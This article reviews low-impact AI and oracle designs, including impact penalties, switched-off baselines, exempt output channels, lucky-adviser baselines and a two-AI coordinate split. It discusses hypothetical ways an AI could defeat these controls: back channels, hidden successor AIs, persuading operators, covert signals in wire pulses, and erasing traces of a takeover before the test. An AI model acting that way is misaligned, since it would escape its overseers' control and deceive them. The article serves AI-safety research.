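# AI that only advises: routing an AI system's intended impact through human decisions

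## How an AI built for low impact can still do something large

A low-impact AI is a proposed AI that would carry out a task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and is a response to the problem that a simple goal that looks harmless in a weak system can be dangerous in a powerful one. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of an AI that is meant to filter spam and could do so by shutting down the internet. An AI meant to cure one patient's cancer could do so by killing her and destroying every cell in her body.

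A low-impact design penalises an AI for change of every kind, on the reasoning that any catastrophe would be a very large change. Designers could instead write exceptions into the goal, such as killing nobody and imprisoning nobody, but that list has to grow with the system's power, and one missing entry may be enough for a disaster. The penalty also applies to very large changes that people want, such as curing a disease or deflecting a comet. One family of proposals tries to solve this problem by letting the AI only give answers or advice, so that any large change comes about through people who decide to act on it.

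### The objective and the switched-off world

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact penalty, which grows the more the AI changes the world, and μ is the weight of the penalty relative to the task score. The AI picks whatever it expects to give the highest U.

The task score, u, needs an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to. Otherwise a large enough gain in u could outweigh any impact penalty. Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact* describes an AI whose score rises with each paperclip it makes, up to a thousand. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that if u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores 0 with no penalty, any plan with a weighted penalty above 1 scores lower than doing nothing, however well it performs the task.

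R also needs a baseline, which is a world to compare the actual one with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI never turns on. To give the AI a definite way to reason about that world, they send the switch-on signal along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the signal's arrival X and its failure ¬X. The AI has low impact if the world it expects given X is not too different from the world it expects given ¬X. This comparison still works if the wire almost never fails, because a probability conditional on an event does not depend on how likely the event is. They would also put the AI in a sealed box to keep people from noticing that it is on, so that its mere existence does not count as a difference between the two worlds.

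Down to the last atom, of course, the two worlds always differ. One of the measures in the paper therefore compares them on a very long list of features, millions or billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w stands for the values of all these features in a possible world w, the penalty is

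R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

the largest gap between the probability of any set of values with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. Nobody has to measure the features. The AI estimates them, and the hope is that it could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the main baselines against which an AI's impact can be measured. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is what would happen if the AI stopped acting now, the baseline for a self-driving car entering a bend is a crash. If it is the world in which the AI never acted, the AI can lower its penalty by reversing an effect it has already had, even if people have come to depend on that effect. Naiff and Goel call this offsetting. Some form of inaction is still a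 common choice of baseline, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes.

Experiments lag well behind the theory. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says that impact measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, small simulated boards that the AI can observe in full. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers studying agents built on language models have mostly looked for unrequested changes during evaluation rather than training.

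### When the wanted result is itself large

Suppose the AI's task is to cure cancer. In the baseline world, people keep dying of the disease. A cure increases the population, reduces hospitals' income and gets heavy news coverage, and each of these departures from the baseline adds to R. Among plans that cure cancer, the objective therefore favours those that cancel the consequences of the cure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people by other means to keep the yearly number of deaths the same.

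Keeping the cure secret would also lower the penalty. Commenters raised a small-scale version of this problem on Armstrong's 2013 post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, in which an AI builds one paperclip inside a box and an explosion then destroys the box and everything in it. One observed that people might still learn whether the AI had made the clip, and might change their research plans as a result. The AI would then have a reason to disable the sensors around the box, or to wait and make the clip in the last few seconds. Another imagined a "cover-up AI" that makes the clip and then very carefully takes over the universe so that nobody ever finds out about either.

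Armstrong answered that he had assumed nobody would observe the AI, and that getting useful work out of it was the next problem. He also argued that hiding a takeover from people would not help, because the penalty depends on what the AI can tell, and the AI could tell a world it had taken over from one it had not. The commenter responded that the AI could accept a detectable difference as long as the penalty for it stayed small. Armstrong's argument is a fair defence against secret takeovers, but it doesn't help with the cancer cure, because a cure that reaches patients also makes a difference that the AI can tell. Making the penalty better at catching hidden changes also makes it more certain to catch the cure.

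Not penalizing the AI for whatever follows from its success is a natural fix, but it can exempt harmful effects too. Yudkowsky's example is an AI told to paint every car pink. We want people to notice the new colour, and we don't want the AI to interfere with their eyesight to stop them, so we exempt all further effects of the cars having turned pink. But the AI might have used a paint made of tiny self-replicating machines, which keep copying themselves after the last car is done and consume whatever is nearby. The exemption covers this as well, because it also follows from the cars having turned pink.

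It is easy to see which of the two effects is acceptable, but hard to write a rule that separates them without relying on a judgment of what is good and bad. Low impact was attractive because nobody would have to teach the AI that judgment. Exempting only typical consequences from the penalty could work for painting a car, because most ways of painting one lead people to notice the colour and very few lead to runaway machines. It would not work for shutting down a nuclear power plant, where people want as little radiation released as possible, not the typical amount. For a narrow task, it might be enough to permit a short list of effects (people feel healthier, more of them are alive, they use more resources) and penalise everything else. This is a reasonable fallback, but somebody still has to get the list right.

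### Turning the penalty down

Another option is to leave R alone and adjust the weight μ. The operators start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it step by step until the AI does something useful.

Armstrong and Levinstein give two reasons to distrust this. The first is that nobody knows the right value of μ, or how finely to divide the steps. The operators might take a million steps while the AI does nothing, then skip past every safe and useful setting to a dangerous one on the next step. The second, more basic reason is that a safe and useful setting may not exist. If people can tell that the AI has done something, the news might spread and affect the later development of AI, economic policy and even philosophy, and an AI that can predict such effects has to count them as part of its impact. For some tasks, then, every μ leads either to no action or to a large impact,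 however carefully the operators tune it.

Naiff and Goel add that the operators might not recognise the dangerous range when they enter it. Some long-term effects may be visible only to the AI, so a setting that has looked safe for a month may already be unsafe.

Newer work lets an algorithm turn the dial. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a language-model agent an objective of the same form, U − λΔ, where λ plays the part of μ. The penalty Δ adds up how differently a set of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks, score a proposed action and a cautious default such as doing nothing. This avoids the need to observe the whole state of the world. After each action the weight changes by the rule

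λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ℓ(t) − α),

where ℓ(t) is the loss just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss that the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the step. A bad outcome raises the weight and a good one lowers it. In the long run the average loss comes down to α or less, whatever situations the agent meets. For mistakes that are frequent and survivable this is a real advance on guessing. It is much less help against the jump that worried Armstrong and Levinstein. The weight rises only after somebody has observed a loss, and because no loss can count for more than 1, one early catastrophe would barely affect the long-run average.

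### Letting the AI speak and people decide

If no setting of the penalty lets the AI cure cancer by its own actions, perhaps it should only describe a cure and leave the rest to doctors. Researchers use the term "oracle" for an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Its answers leave through a single output channel, such as a wire or a text field, and the people who receive them are free to ignore them.

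Armstrong and Levinstein point out that we cannot list in advance all the harms we want to avoid, but we can usually describe the good result we want. With an oracle, the impact penalty can strictly limit everything the machine does directly, while the intended impact comes through its answer and what people choose to do with it.

However, an answer still affects the world when somebody reads it. In a 2012 comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky described how this could cause trouble. Somebody asks an oracle whether a certain Turing machine halts, that is, whether a particular computer program ever finishes running. The oracle answers "YES". Reading the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze disturbs the air in a way that prevents a hurricane from destroying Florida. In the baseline world Florida is in ruins, so the oracle breaks out of its box and destroys Florida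 in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

The story is a joke, but it shows that an oracle's answer can have an impact without anyone acting on it. The oracle gave a true one-word answer to a mathematical question, and the reader's body reacted to it.

Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, not on physical causation. A sneeze may well determine whether a hurricane forms, but the oracle can't know whether it will cause one or prevent one. He suggested imagining a million switches, with a hurricane forming if an odd number of them are on. If the oracle can only guess at the state of one switch, with even odds, then flipping a different switch leaves its estimate of a hurricane at exactly 50%. Partial uncertainty about many switches has almost the same effect. If the oracle is 75% sure of the state of each of a hundred switches and knows all the others perfectly,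 flipping one of the known switches shifts its estimate by less than one part in 10³⁰. The sneeze would therefore have almost no effect on a penalty computed from such estimates, and the oracle would not interfere in Florida.

A commenter called Wedrifid objected that the hurricane either happens or does not, whatever anybody believes about it. That is true, but it doesn't affect the penalty. His next example was much stronger. The question is again whether a Turing machine halts, but this machine has been built so that the answer proves a theorem. The researchers do not yet know that the theorem is the missing piece in a problem of applied physics, but the oracle does. It predicts that the proof will lead to a new way of producing energy, and then to one of several futures that are all far from the baseline. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show the researchers that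 the answer matters. The oracle therefore expects a large impact whatever it says, and its objective requires it to cancel that impact by any means it has.

Yudkowsky endorsed the example and argued that one predictable consequence is enough. In his more domestic version, an answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle does everything it can to reunite them.

Christiano's reply deals with accidents like the sneeze, but the penalty still counts the foreseeable effects of an answer. This matters because the answers people most want have foreseeable effects. Someone who asks for a cancer cure is hoping for them. For an oracle to be useful, its designers have to exclude the effects of its answer from the calculation. They can exempt the message from the penalty, stop counting effects before anyone reads it, or reward the AI only when an erasure event, a random event arranged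 in advance, has kept everyone from reading the answer.

### Three routes to harm

When the effects of an AI's answer no longer count toward its impact, harm can still occur in three ways, and a design that prevents one may not prevent the others.

The AI may use a back channel, meaning any route into the world other than its output channel. The oracle that breaks out of its box to destroy Florida does this. So would an AI that sent out hidden helpers to wait until the penalty no longer applied, a possibility Christiano raised. An impact penalty is most useful against back channels, because none of the AI's intended impact goes through them.

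An AI can manipulate its readers through the proper channel, by choosing its message to influence their decisions in ways other than informing them. Naiff and Goel mention an agent that gets round a limit on its own power by convincing a human to do its bidding. In 2012, Christiano considered a version of the design in which the operators destroy the AI before they read what it wrote. He thought that even then it could choose its answer maliciously, and he was "very skeptical about the possibility of preventing that". An AI has a reason to manipulate its readers only if its objective rewards it for what they do.

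Even an AI with no such motive can give an honest answer with consequences that its readers did not foresee. In Wedrifid's example, the oracle foresaw the new energy technology but the researchers did not. In the sneeze example, nobody could have known the consequences. People can also misuse a correct answer. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought that a properly built oracle would operate safely, but he would have switched it on only if he and a few people he trusted were the only ones with access.

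The same words can belong to either of these last two routes, so the person who hears them can't tell which from the words alone. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* recalled the story of King Croesus, who asked the oracle whether he should attack the Persians and heard that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the prophecy proved accurate because the empire he destroyed was his own. The oracle manipulated Croesus if it chose those words to get him to attack, but if it was only reporting what it foresaw, he misread an honest answer.

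## Exempting the AI's message from the impact penalty

A comet is heading for the Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the Moon that could vaporise it, but they don't have enough data to aim. They ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI has the crude goal of saving all humans, and it is unconfined, free to move about and use any tools. It supplies the coordinates, then switches itself off without doing anything else.

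Armstrong described this case in a 2013 post, *Reduced impact AI*, as the behaviour he wanted an impact penalty to produce. Earlier that year, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, he had relied on an explosion to destroy everything the AI made, inside a cloud of chaotic antimatter that made any remaining effects impossible to predict. That method would not work here, because the coordinates have to get out and change the planet's future. He therefore proposed letting the AI's message affect the world without penalty, while penalising every effect that reaches the world by another route.

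### Looking for traces after fifty years

Armstrong and Levinstein explain the penalty using the example of a 19th-century Londoner. Even with a partial description of this person and all the evidence available today, we can't tell whether the person existed. Any impact they had is lost in the noise of the world. Armstrong's test for the AI is similar. Fifty years after the AI starts, could an investigator with data about the whole world tell whether it had ever run?

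The investigator is a hypothetical version of the AI with almost unlimited memory and time to think, because the real AI might be able to fool any human investigator, or might have left no humans alive. P stands for the probabilities this ideal version would assign, and P′ for the real AI's rougher estimates. The real AI can't calculate P exactly, but Armstrong assumes it can make sensible guesses about P, including how much more certain the ideal version would be.

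The investigator's evidence comes from a slice of the future about a metre thick, made up of every point fifty years ahead. Nothing can get from today to a date sixty years ahead without crossing it. S is all the information in the slice, meaning the position and velocity of every particle, with small errors added. The test would not work without these errors, because in a deterministic universe exact data would let P reconstruct the entire past and find the AI however little it had done.

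As in the basic design, X means that the signal to switch on the AI arrives, and ¬X means that it fails. B stands for what was known about the world beforehand. The strength of the evidence that the AI ran is the likelihood ratio

P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B).

The numerator is the probability of finding this particular slice if the AI ran, and the denominator is the probability of finding it if the AI did not run. A ratio of 1 means the slice is no evidence either way. If an investigator began with even odds, a ratio of 1,000 would make them almost certain that the AI had run.

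The AI can't know S in advance, partly because S depends on what the AI does, so it estimates the expected ratio for each possible action and prefers actions that keep the ratio low. A private room keeps people from seeing whether the AI is on, as the sealed box does in the basic design. After an hour, the operators overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously.

Armstrong admits that the design so far is "a very complicated way of doing nothing". He then adds a task score U, between 0 and 1, and subtracts the expected ratio multiplied by a weight λ. This brings back the problem of choosing the weight. Suppose the Earth has one chance in a thousand of surviving without the AI's help and is almost sure to survive with it. Survival alone then raises the ratio to about 1,000. A weight low enough to let the AI save the Earth would also let it make any other change that is no easier to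 detect, and few changes are easier to detect than the Earth's unexpected survival.

### Comparing two worlds with the same message

Armstrong's next step is to tell the investigator what the message was. If O is the message that leaves through the output channel, the ratio becomes

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, O, B).

The penalty now depends on whether the slice contains any evidence of the AI beyond what the message gives. In both worlds the operators receive the right coordinates, fire the laser and destroy the comet, so the Earth's survival no longer adds to the penalty. A fleet of machines that the AI had secretly built would still count.

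The bottom line describes a situation in which the AI never ran but its message arrived anyway. Armstrong explains this by imagining that, if the switch-on signal fails, random fluctuations in a noisy gas determine what is sent down the output wire. The result would almost always be gibberish, but very occasionally it would be exactly the message the AI would have sent. A commenter put the chance of the gas producing a given 100-byte message at about 1 in 10²⁴¹. In principle this doesn't matter, because the calculation assumes the message has arrived and covers only what follows.

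Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, found a mistake in this. If the investigator learned that the signal had failed but perfect coordinates had come down the wire anyway, it would think it far more likely that the AI had started in some other way than that the gas had produced them by chance. A cosmic ray might have set the AI off, for example. The comparison world would then contain a working AI too. If that AI had taken over the Earth, a takeover would look equally probable in both worlds, and the penalty would not count it.

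Armstrong corrected the formula by writing Õ in the bottom line. Õ is the same message as O, with the added condition that the gas typed it and nothing else did. The AI then picks the action with the highest value of

E′(U) − λE′[P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)],

where E′ means the value that the real AI expects, using its own estimates.

The commenter who worked out the odds thought this did not settle why the gas typed the message. Pure luck has a chance of 1 in 10²⁴¹, so almost any other explanation is more probable, including aliens who can control chaotic gases or a simulation whose makers are playing a prank. An AI that took such possibilities seriously might decide that only its immediate surroundings were real and not care about destroying the rest. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time, since a gas can easily get one bit right by luck.

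In a 2015 follow-up, Armstrong looked instead for messages that something other than the AI could credibly have produced.

The operators' behavior also complicates the comparison world. If the signal failed, they would probably suspect a fault and try again, so a world meant to have no AI would soon have one. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this problem in a footnote and think other methods could make the AI disregard later attempts, but they don't work out the details.

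### Scoring three ways to save the Earth

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what the finished penalty rules out. Suppose λ is 0.1 and sending the coordinates alone earns a task score of 0.95, since some people will still die of other causes. Suppose also that a successor AI, left running to protect people for decades, would raise the score to 0.99. The original AI could build this successor secretly and hide it outside the room. Or it could send the coordinates with instructions for building the successor and try to persuade the operators to build it.

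| Action | Task score U | Expected ratio | U − λ × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Send the coordinates alone | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Send the coordinates and hide a successor AI | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | about −100,000 |
| Send the coordinates and persuade the operators to build the successor | 0.99 | 1 | 0.89 |

The hidden successor leaves traces throughout the slice. In the comparison world, the gas typed only the coordinates, so nobody built a successor. A slice that contains one is therefore a million times more probable if the AI ran, and the penalty makes building one much worse than doing nothing.

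If the AI sends the persuasive message, the gas in the comparison world has typed the same message. The operators in both worlds read the same words, reach the same conclusion and build the same machine, so the two futures match, the ratio stays at 1, and the AI incurs no extra penalty. On these numbers, persuasion scores higher than sending the coordinates alone, because what the operators do next counts toward the crude goal of saving all humans.

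The penalty still prevents some kinds of persuasion. If the AI talked the operators into letting it out of the room, the futures would differ, because in the comparison world the operators would open the door and find the machine switched off. The penalty does not apply to persuasion when the message alone is enough to bring about the result, such as when it contains instructions for building something.

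Armstrong wrote that he had mainly built a "no back channels for action" AI, not a reduced-impact AI as such. Armstrong and Levinstein call the method "Unsafe output channel" and say that it confines the risk to the output, which can still be very dangerous. In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong said that with this method "the output channel is the only unsafe part of the system", but that the AI could still use its message to take over in the traditional way, without needing to do anything subtle.

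One commenter asked why anyone would use this design when they could simply lock the AI in a box with one way out. Armstrong conceded that, for the moment, there was little difference between his design and a really well-boxed AI. Another commenter made a better case for the design, pointing out that a computer with no network connection still emits sound and electromagnetic waves, and that a smarter AI would find more ways to use them. The penalty gives the AI a reason to avoid such leaks, so greater intelligence makes it better at avoiding them. This is an advantage over a box, but only for back channels, and as the first commenter replied, the weak point is the person sitting at the terminal.

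### Erasing the evidence before the test

The test measures the state of the world in fifty years' time, which might leave the AI unconstrained until then. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back.

Armstrong replied that the clean-up would be extraordinarily hard. The AI would have to move materials to where they would have been, recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and make new people with memories of lives they never led. Light carrying the true history would already have left the solar system. The AI could put mirrors around the solar system to catch it, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. He also suggested making the data more exact further from the Earth, so that escaped light would be harder to cover up.

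The commenter replied that the AI could use its exempt message to help with the concealment, by choosing coordinates that break the comet into a dense cloud of dust. The cloud would hide the Earth from the rest of the universe for 49 years, so the AI would only have to restore the Earth. Armstrong said he would have to think about that. He was more willing to accept the commenter's proposal to add a second slice at sixty years, to catch subtle changes that got past the first, and suggested testing the whole period between the two.

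Another commenter worried about how much error to add to S. Too little would let P always detect that the AI ran, so the penalty would no longer separate careful from reckless behaviour, while too much might hide a takeover. Armstrong thought there was plenty of room between these extremes. Small events inside a room are very hard to reconstruct fifty years later, whereas an AI spreading across the universe would be obvious even in poor data, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. If the designers added too little error, he expected the AI to do nothing.

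His answer works better for open conquest than for a small change that grows later, such as a slight shift in how people develop AI. In the later paper, Armstrong and Levinstein also take the problem of too little noise more seriously. They accept that an ideal investigator with the whole slice might always detect the AI, so they propose measuring how much of the data the investigator would need. They take a random sample of the slice and enlarge it until the expected ratio passes 10 in either direction. A small sample would reveal an AI that reshaped the world, because it would leave traces everywhere, while detecting an AI that changed very little would take a large one.

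In all of these versions, the AI calculates what an examination of the future would find, without anyone carrying one out, so the penalty is only as good as the AI's estimates. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the AI a reason to alter its model of the world until it believes that its impact is low. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the reply that an AI committed to low impact would want to preserve an accurate measure of it, but they are not fully reassured. For instance, if the designers had defined P′ as the output of a certain piece of hardware, the AI could change the hardware.

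### How much the wire can carry

Because the message is exempt, the scheme depends on which outputs count as the message. A commenter thought that choosing the range of permitted outputs might be as hard as building a general AI. If the range is too narrow, the AI can't give a useful answer and the comet destroys everything, yet the AI passes the test because no evidence remains that it existed. If the range is too wide, the AI can pursue its goal through the message indefinitely.

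The commenter argued that some questions may have no safe range. One example was how to build a laser on the Moon and aim it within twelve months, which requires an answer far longer than a pair of numbers. Splitting the problem among several AIs might not help, because they could coordinate their answers to have the same effect as one long message.

Armstrong agreed that the definition of the output might be the key to the whole problem. For the comet, he thought it would be enough to define O as the output of one particular wire and ensure that people learned nothing useful by any other means. The commenter warned that the AI could encode a second signal alongside the coordinates by varying the length of the wire's electrical pulses, and therefore wanted the wire to carry only as many bits as the answer requires.

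Whether the exemption covers a signal hidden in the pulses depends on how O is defined. If O means only the coordinates, the hidden signal is a back channel, and its effects still count towards the penalty. If O means everything sent down the wire, the hidden signal is exempt too. Armstrong's definition is easier to state, but it makes the commenter's limit on the number of bits essential.

Bare coordinates could also do harm. One commenter imagined the AI aiming the laser to shrink the comet and send the rest into a chosen city. Armstrong couldn't see what an AI that wanted to save humans would gain from this. Another commenter had met people who could argue lucidly that destroying a particular city would benefit humanity overall, for example by making it less likely that someone with a political motive later causes human extinction. A superintelligent AI could presumably reason the same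 way. The penalty would not stop it, because the gas would have typed the same coordinates and the city would be destroyed in both worlds.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, discussed a version of this in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. If people already have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use an AI that only solves mathematical problems, which she thought could be safe. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, even a "correct" coordinate might affect the world in a way nobody intended. Her version is safer because people have already described the problem completely, which they can't do for most problems that would call for a superintelligent adviser.

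### What people learn when the answer works

The coordinates lead to the comet's destruction, but they also show everyone that the AI works. Armstrong expected that demonstration to have a large effect even if the AI had answered only one question correctly, because people would rush to build more AIs.

Armstrong's formula exempts both the saving of the planet and any boom in AI development that follows. In the comparison world, the operators also receive coordinates that save the planet. As long as the room hides whether the AI was on, they also credit the AI and go on to build more of them. The boom therefore adds nothing to the penalty, even though nobody requested it. A commenter asked what would happen if people built a second AI within the fifty years. Armstrong said that this was fine if they would have built it anyway. If they built it because the first one had worked, the designers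 would need to make sure that those people had learned of the success only through the output channel.

Designers can exempt from the penalty the knowledge that the AI works, without letting the AI send a message. Armstrong's example is a camera that films the AI. The video would count as part of O, even though the AI is not supposed to communicate through it, so the penalty would ignore whatever people learned from watching. He added that filming the AI would not be safe, presumably because it could communicate through the video anyway.

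Exempting the coordinates while still penalising the excitement they cause is harder, because people's survival itself shows them that the AI works. Armstrong suggested reducing, but not removing, the penalty for effects that pass through the message, so that the AI could influence the future more easily this way than by other routes. That would discourage the AI from starting a boom in AI development. It would also penalise saving the Earth, so the designers would again have to find a weight low enough for the AI to act and high enough to keep it safe.

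## Advice compared with a lucky guess, and a message split between two AIs

Exempting an AI's message from the impact penalty leaves the AI free to persuade its readers. In a paper written in 2015 and posted in 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein describe two schemes meant to make the message itself safe. In one, the AI can give only advice that somebody might have given by luck. In the other, two AIs each supply half of an answer, and either half alone changes almost nothing.

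### A lucky adviser as the baseline

A noisy gas almost never types a sensible sentence, so any such sentence shows that the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put a stand-in adviser in the box to answer if the AI fails to start. The stand-in could be a chatbot, a random selection of messages from the internet, a human volunteer, or a whole brain emulation (a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain). They suggest that the volunteer might be about to die or sworn to eternal silence, so that nobody finds out afterwards who wrote the message.

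A sensible message is then no longer a sign that the AI ran. But an AI with a strong impact penalty will imitate the stand-in as closely as it can, so its advice will be no better than the stand-in's.

To get something better, the operators arrange to make an announcement. Suppose they want stock market advice. If their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they will announce that "the AI's advice was good". Call this announcement A. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make it:

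R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|.

As before, X means that the AI turns on, and V_w is the long list of features that describes a world. The first probability concerns worlds where the AI gave advice and the operators got rich, and the second concerns worlds where the stand-in gave advice and the operators also got rich. Because the operators get rich in both cases, their wealth does not add to the penalty. Any other effect of the AI's advice does, unless lucky advice would have had the same effect.

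In the paper's simplest example, the AI recommends one stock from a list of a thousand. If the AI is off, a random device picks the stock instead. A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others, so P(A | ¬X) is exactly 1/1000. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a result that could have happened anyway much more likely.

This scheme penalises the persuasion that an exempt message allows, because the two worlds now share only the success, not the message. Very few stand-ins would both make the operators rich and persuade them to build a superintelligent machine, so a world containing one that did both would stand out.

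The scheme uses an announcement because an announcement is easier to define than getting rich. Telling an AI to bring about the announcement would be very dangerous, since it could fake the success or force the operators to speak. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the announcement is safe here because it is used only to identify successful worlds among those without the AI, where it is a good enough sign of success. But this works only if real luck causes the announcement more often than error does. If the stand-in succeeds one time in a thousand and the operators wrongly announce success one time in a hundred, about ten out of eleven comparison worlds contain a false announcement. A world in which the AI's bad advice led to a false announcement would not stand out among them.

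### How much protection luck gives

Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A | ¬X) not to be too low, but they don't calculate how much protection a given value provides. A simple bound follows from the definition of conditional probability. For any harm H,

P(H | A, ¬X) = P(H and A | ¬X) / P(A | ¬X) ≤ P(H | ¬X) / P(A | ¬X),

because H and A together can't be more probable than H alone. Looking only at the lucky worlds can therefore make a harm more common, but by no more than a factor of 1/P(A | ¬X).

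Suppose that a disaster follows the stand-in's advice one time in a million. The bound then works out as follows.

| Chance that the stand-in succeeds | Highest possible chance of disaster, given success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 (no protection) |

The guarantee weakens as the request becomes harder to fulfil by luck. It is still useful for picking one stock out of a thousand. But if the operators want a cure for cancer and the stand-in has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, the bound would still hold even if every cure found by luck led to disaster. Unfortunately, people would most want a superintelligent adviser for requests as hard as this.

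The bound describes the worst case, in which every disaster happens in a world where the advice succeeded. It is much too pessimistic for the random stock pick, because the device has a 1/1000 chance of matching the winner whichever stock wins and whatever else happens that year. If the operators' purchase has no wider effects, a correct pick is no evidence of a war or a crash, and the chance of disaster stays at one in a million.

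The same strategy can also cause both success and disaster. A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post *The AI, the best human advisor* pointed out that a human adviser might devise a strategy that leads to a market crash or civil wars and sets the client up to profit from them. Such strategies could be rare among all the advice a person might give but much more common among the advice that succeeds. The commenter saw the chance of success as an adjustable setting that trades the quality of the advice against the risk.

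The bound also applies only to the comparison world. It protects the real world only to the extent that the penalty keeps the two worlds similar, and the formula for R above does this weakly. The formula takes one complete set of feature values at a time, so a disaster that could unfold in billions of slightly different ways might add very little to the probability of any one set. A measure that added up the differences over all the sets would avoid this problem.

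The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor derived a similar bound in a different way. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces her "quantilizer" with the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the best fraction q of them. *When to use quantilization* explains that this makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the original range, which limits the expected harm by the same factor. Setting q equal to P(A | ¬X) gives the luck bound. But the limit applies directly to how a quantilizer chooses its actions, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's AI looks for the best message it can find and relies on the penalty to keep the results within the range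 of luck.

### The best advice a person could have given

In *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong uses a brain emulation as the stand-in. The operators want ten million dollars within a year. They run the emulation fast enough to give it three weeks of thinking time, and he supposes that it has a 0.1% chance of producing advice that would get them the money. The AI is almost certain to produce such advice.

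If the operators get rich, that is evidence of about 1,000 to 1 that the AI wrote the advice. The penalty ignores this evidence and counts only other evidence of the AI's involvement in the world fifty years later. A sensible emulation would almost never write a message that leads to self-replicating machines covering the universe, so Armstrong concludes that the AI's message could not contain secret code for this either. He hopes the result would be the best advice a human could ever give.

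Armstrong adds two conditions. The goal must not be too extreme, because the AI can hide more of its own impact inside a goal that has a larger impact. The chance of succeeding by luck should also be above about 1 in 10,000, since below that "odd events start happening". One commenter was pleased that the scheme held the AI to the level of a very lucky and intelligent human, and proposed asking it for a better approach to safe AI. This is a poor question by Armstrong's conditions, because a person with three weeks to think is very unlikely to answer it.

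One odd event is that another AI wrote the message. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines this possibility for AI models trained to predict data about the world. Such a model should always assign some probability to a superintelligent AI having produced part of that data. The probability generally rises when the operators ask for something people are unlikely to produce on their own, such as a good way to make AI safe. Suppose the chance that a human solves the problem is one in a billion, and the chance that another AI is present and solves it is one in a million. If the model's prediction contains a solution, the other AI is about a thousand times more likely than the human to be its author. Dewey found the same fault in the noisy gas, where a world meant to have no AI turned out to contain one.

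Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested dropping the emulation and training the AI on human writing. It would then produce whatever text was most likely to have come from a human, given that the text solved the problem. This design is simpler and, with today's language models, much closer to something people could build. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns about this case. The model could be dangerous without being superintelligent itself, because an accurate prediction of what a malign superintelligence would write may do the same damage.

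Some commenters didn't trust the human either. One argued that a person with the same power as an AI would be no less likely to destroy the universe, by accident or on purpose. The scheme gives the emulation much less power, since it can send only one message. Armstrong agreed that too much computing time would make it unsafe, so he allowed only three weeks.

He left open what happens if the parties disagree about the odds. The operators, the AI and the idealised investigator that examines the future each estimate the emulation's chance of success, and the scheme should work if their estimates match. They will match for a random pick from a thousand stocks, but the chance that a simulated person makes ten million dollars is much more open to dispute.

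### Half an answer from each of two AIs

The other scheme again uses the laser, this time aimed at an asteroid. Armstrong first described it in the post *High impact from low impact*, where he wrote that allowing a special output channel "feels like cheating". One AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate for the laser, and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. X now means that Alice is on, and Y means that Bob is on.

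Alice wants to give the correct x-coordinate and to have a low impact, but only in worlds where Bob is off. It is indifferent, or nearly so, to what happens if Bob is on. Bob's objective is the mirror image. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each coordinate has a thousand possible values, and that a random value replaces the answer of an AI that is off. The chance that the laser hits the asteroid is then:

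| | Bob off | Bob on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice off | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Alice on | 1 in 1,000 | almost certain |

Alice considers only the column where Bob is off. There, a correct x-coordinate raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is a small impact, so Alice gives it. Bob considers only the row where Alice is off and gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. The operators have made it almost certain that both AIs turn on, so the laser hits. Neither AI counts the hit as part of its impact.

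Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on and still answer correctly, because its objective gives no weight to worlds where Bob is on. The scheme therefore doesn't depend on fooling Alice, contrary to one commenter who sarcastically congratulated Armstrong on outsmarting an AI and expected it to suspect a trick and give the wrong coordinate.

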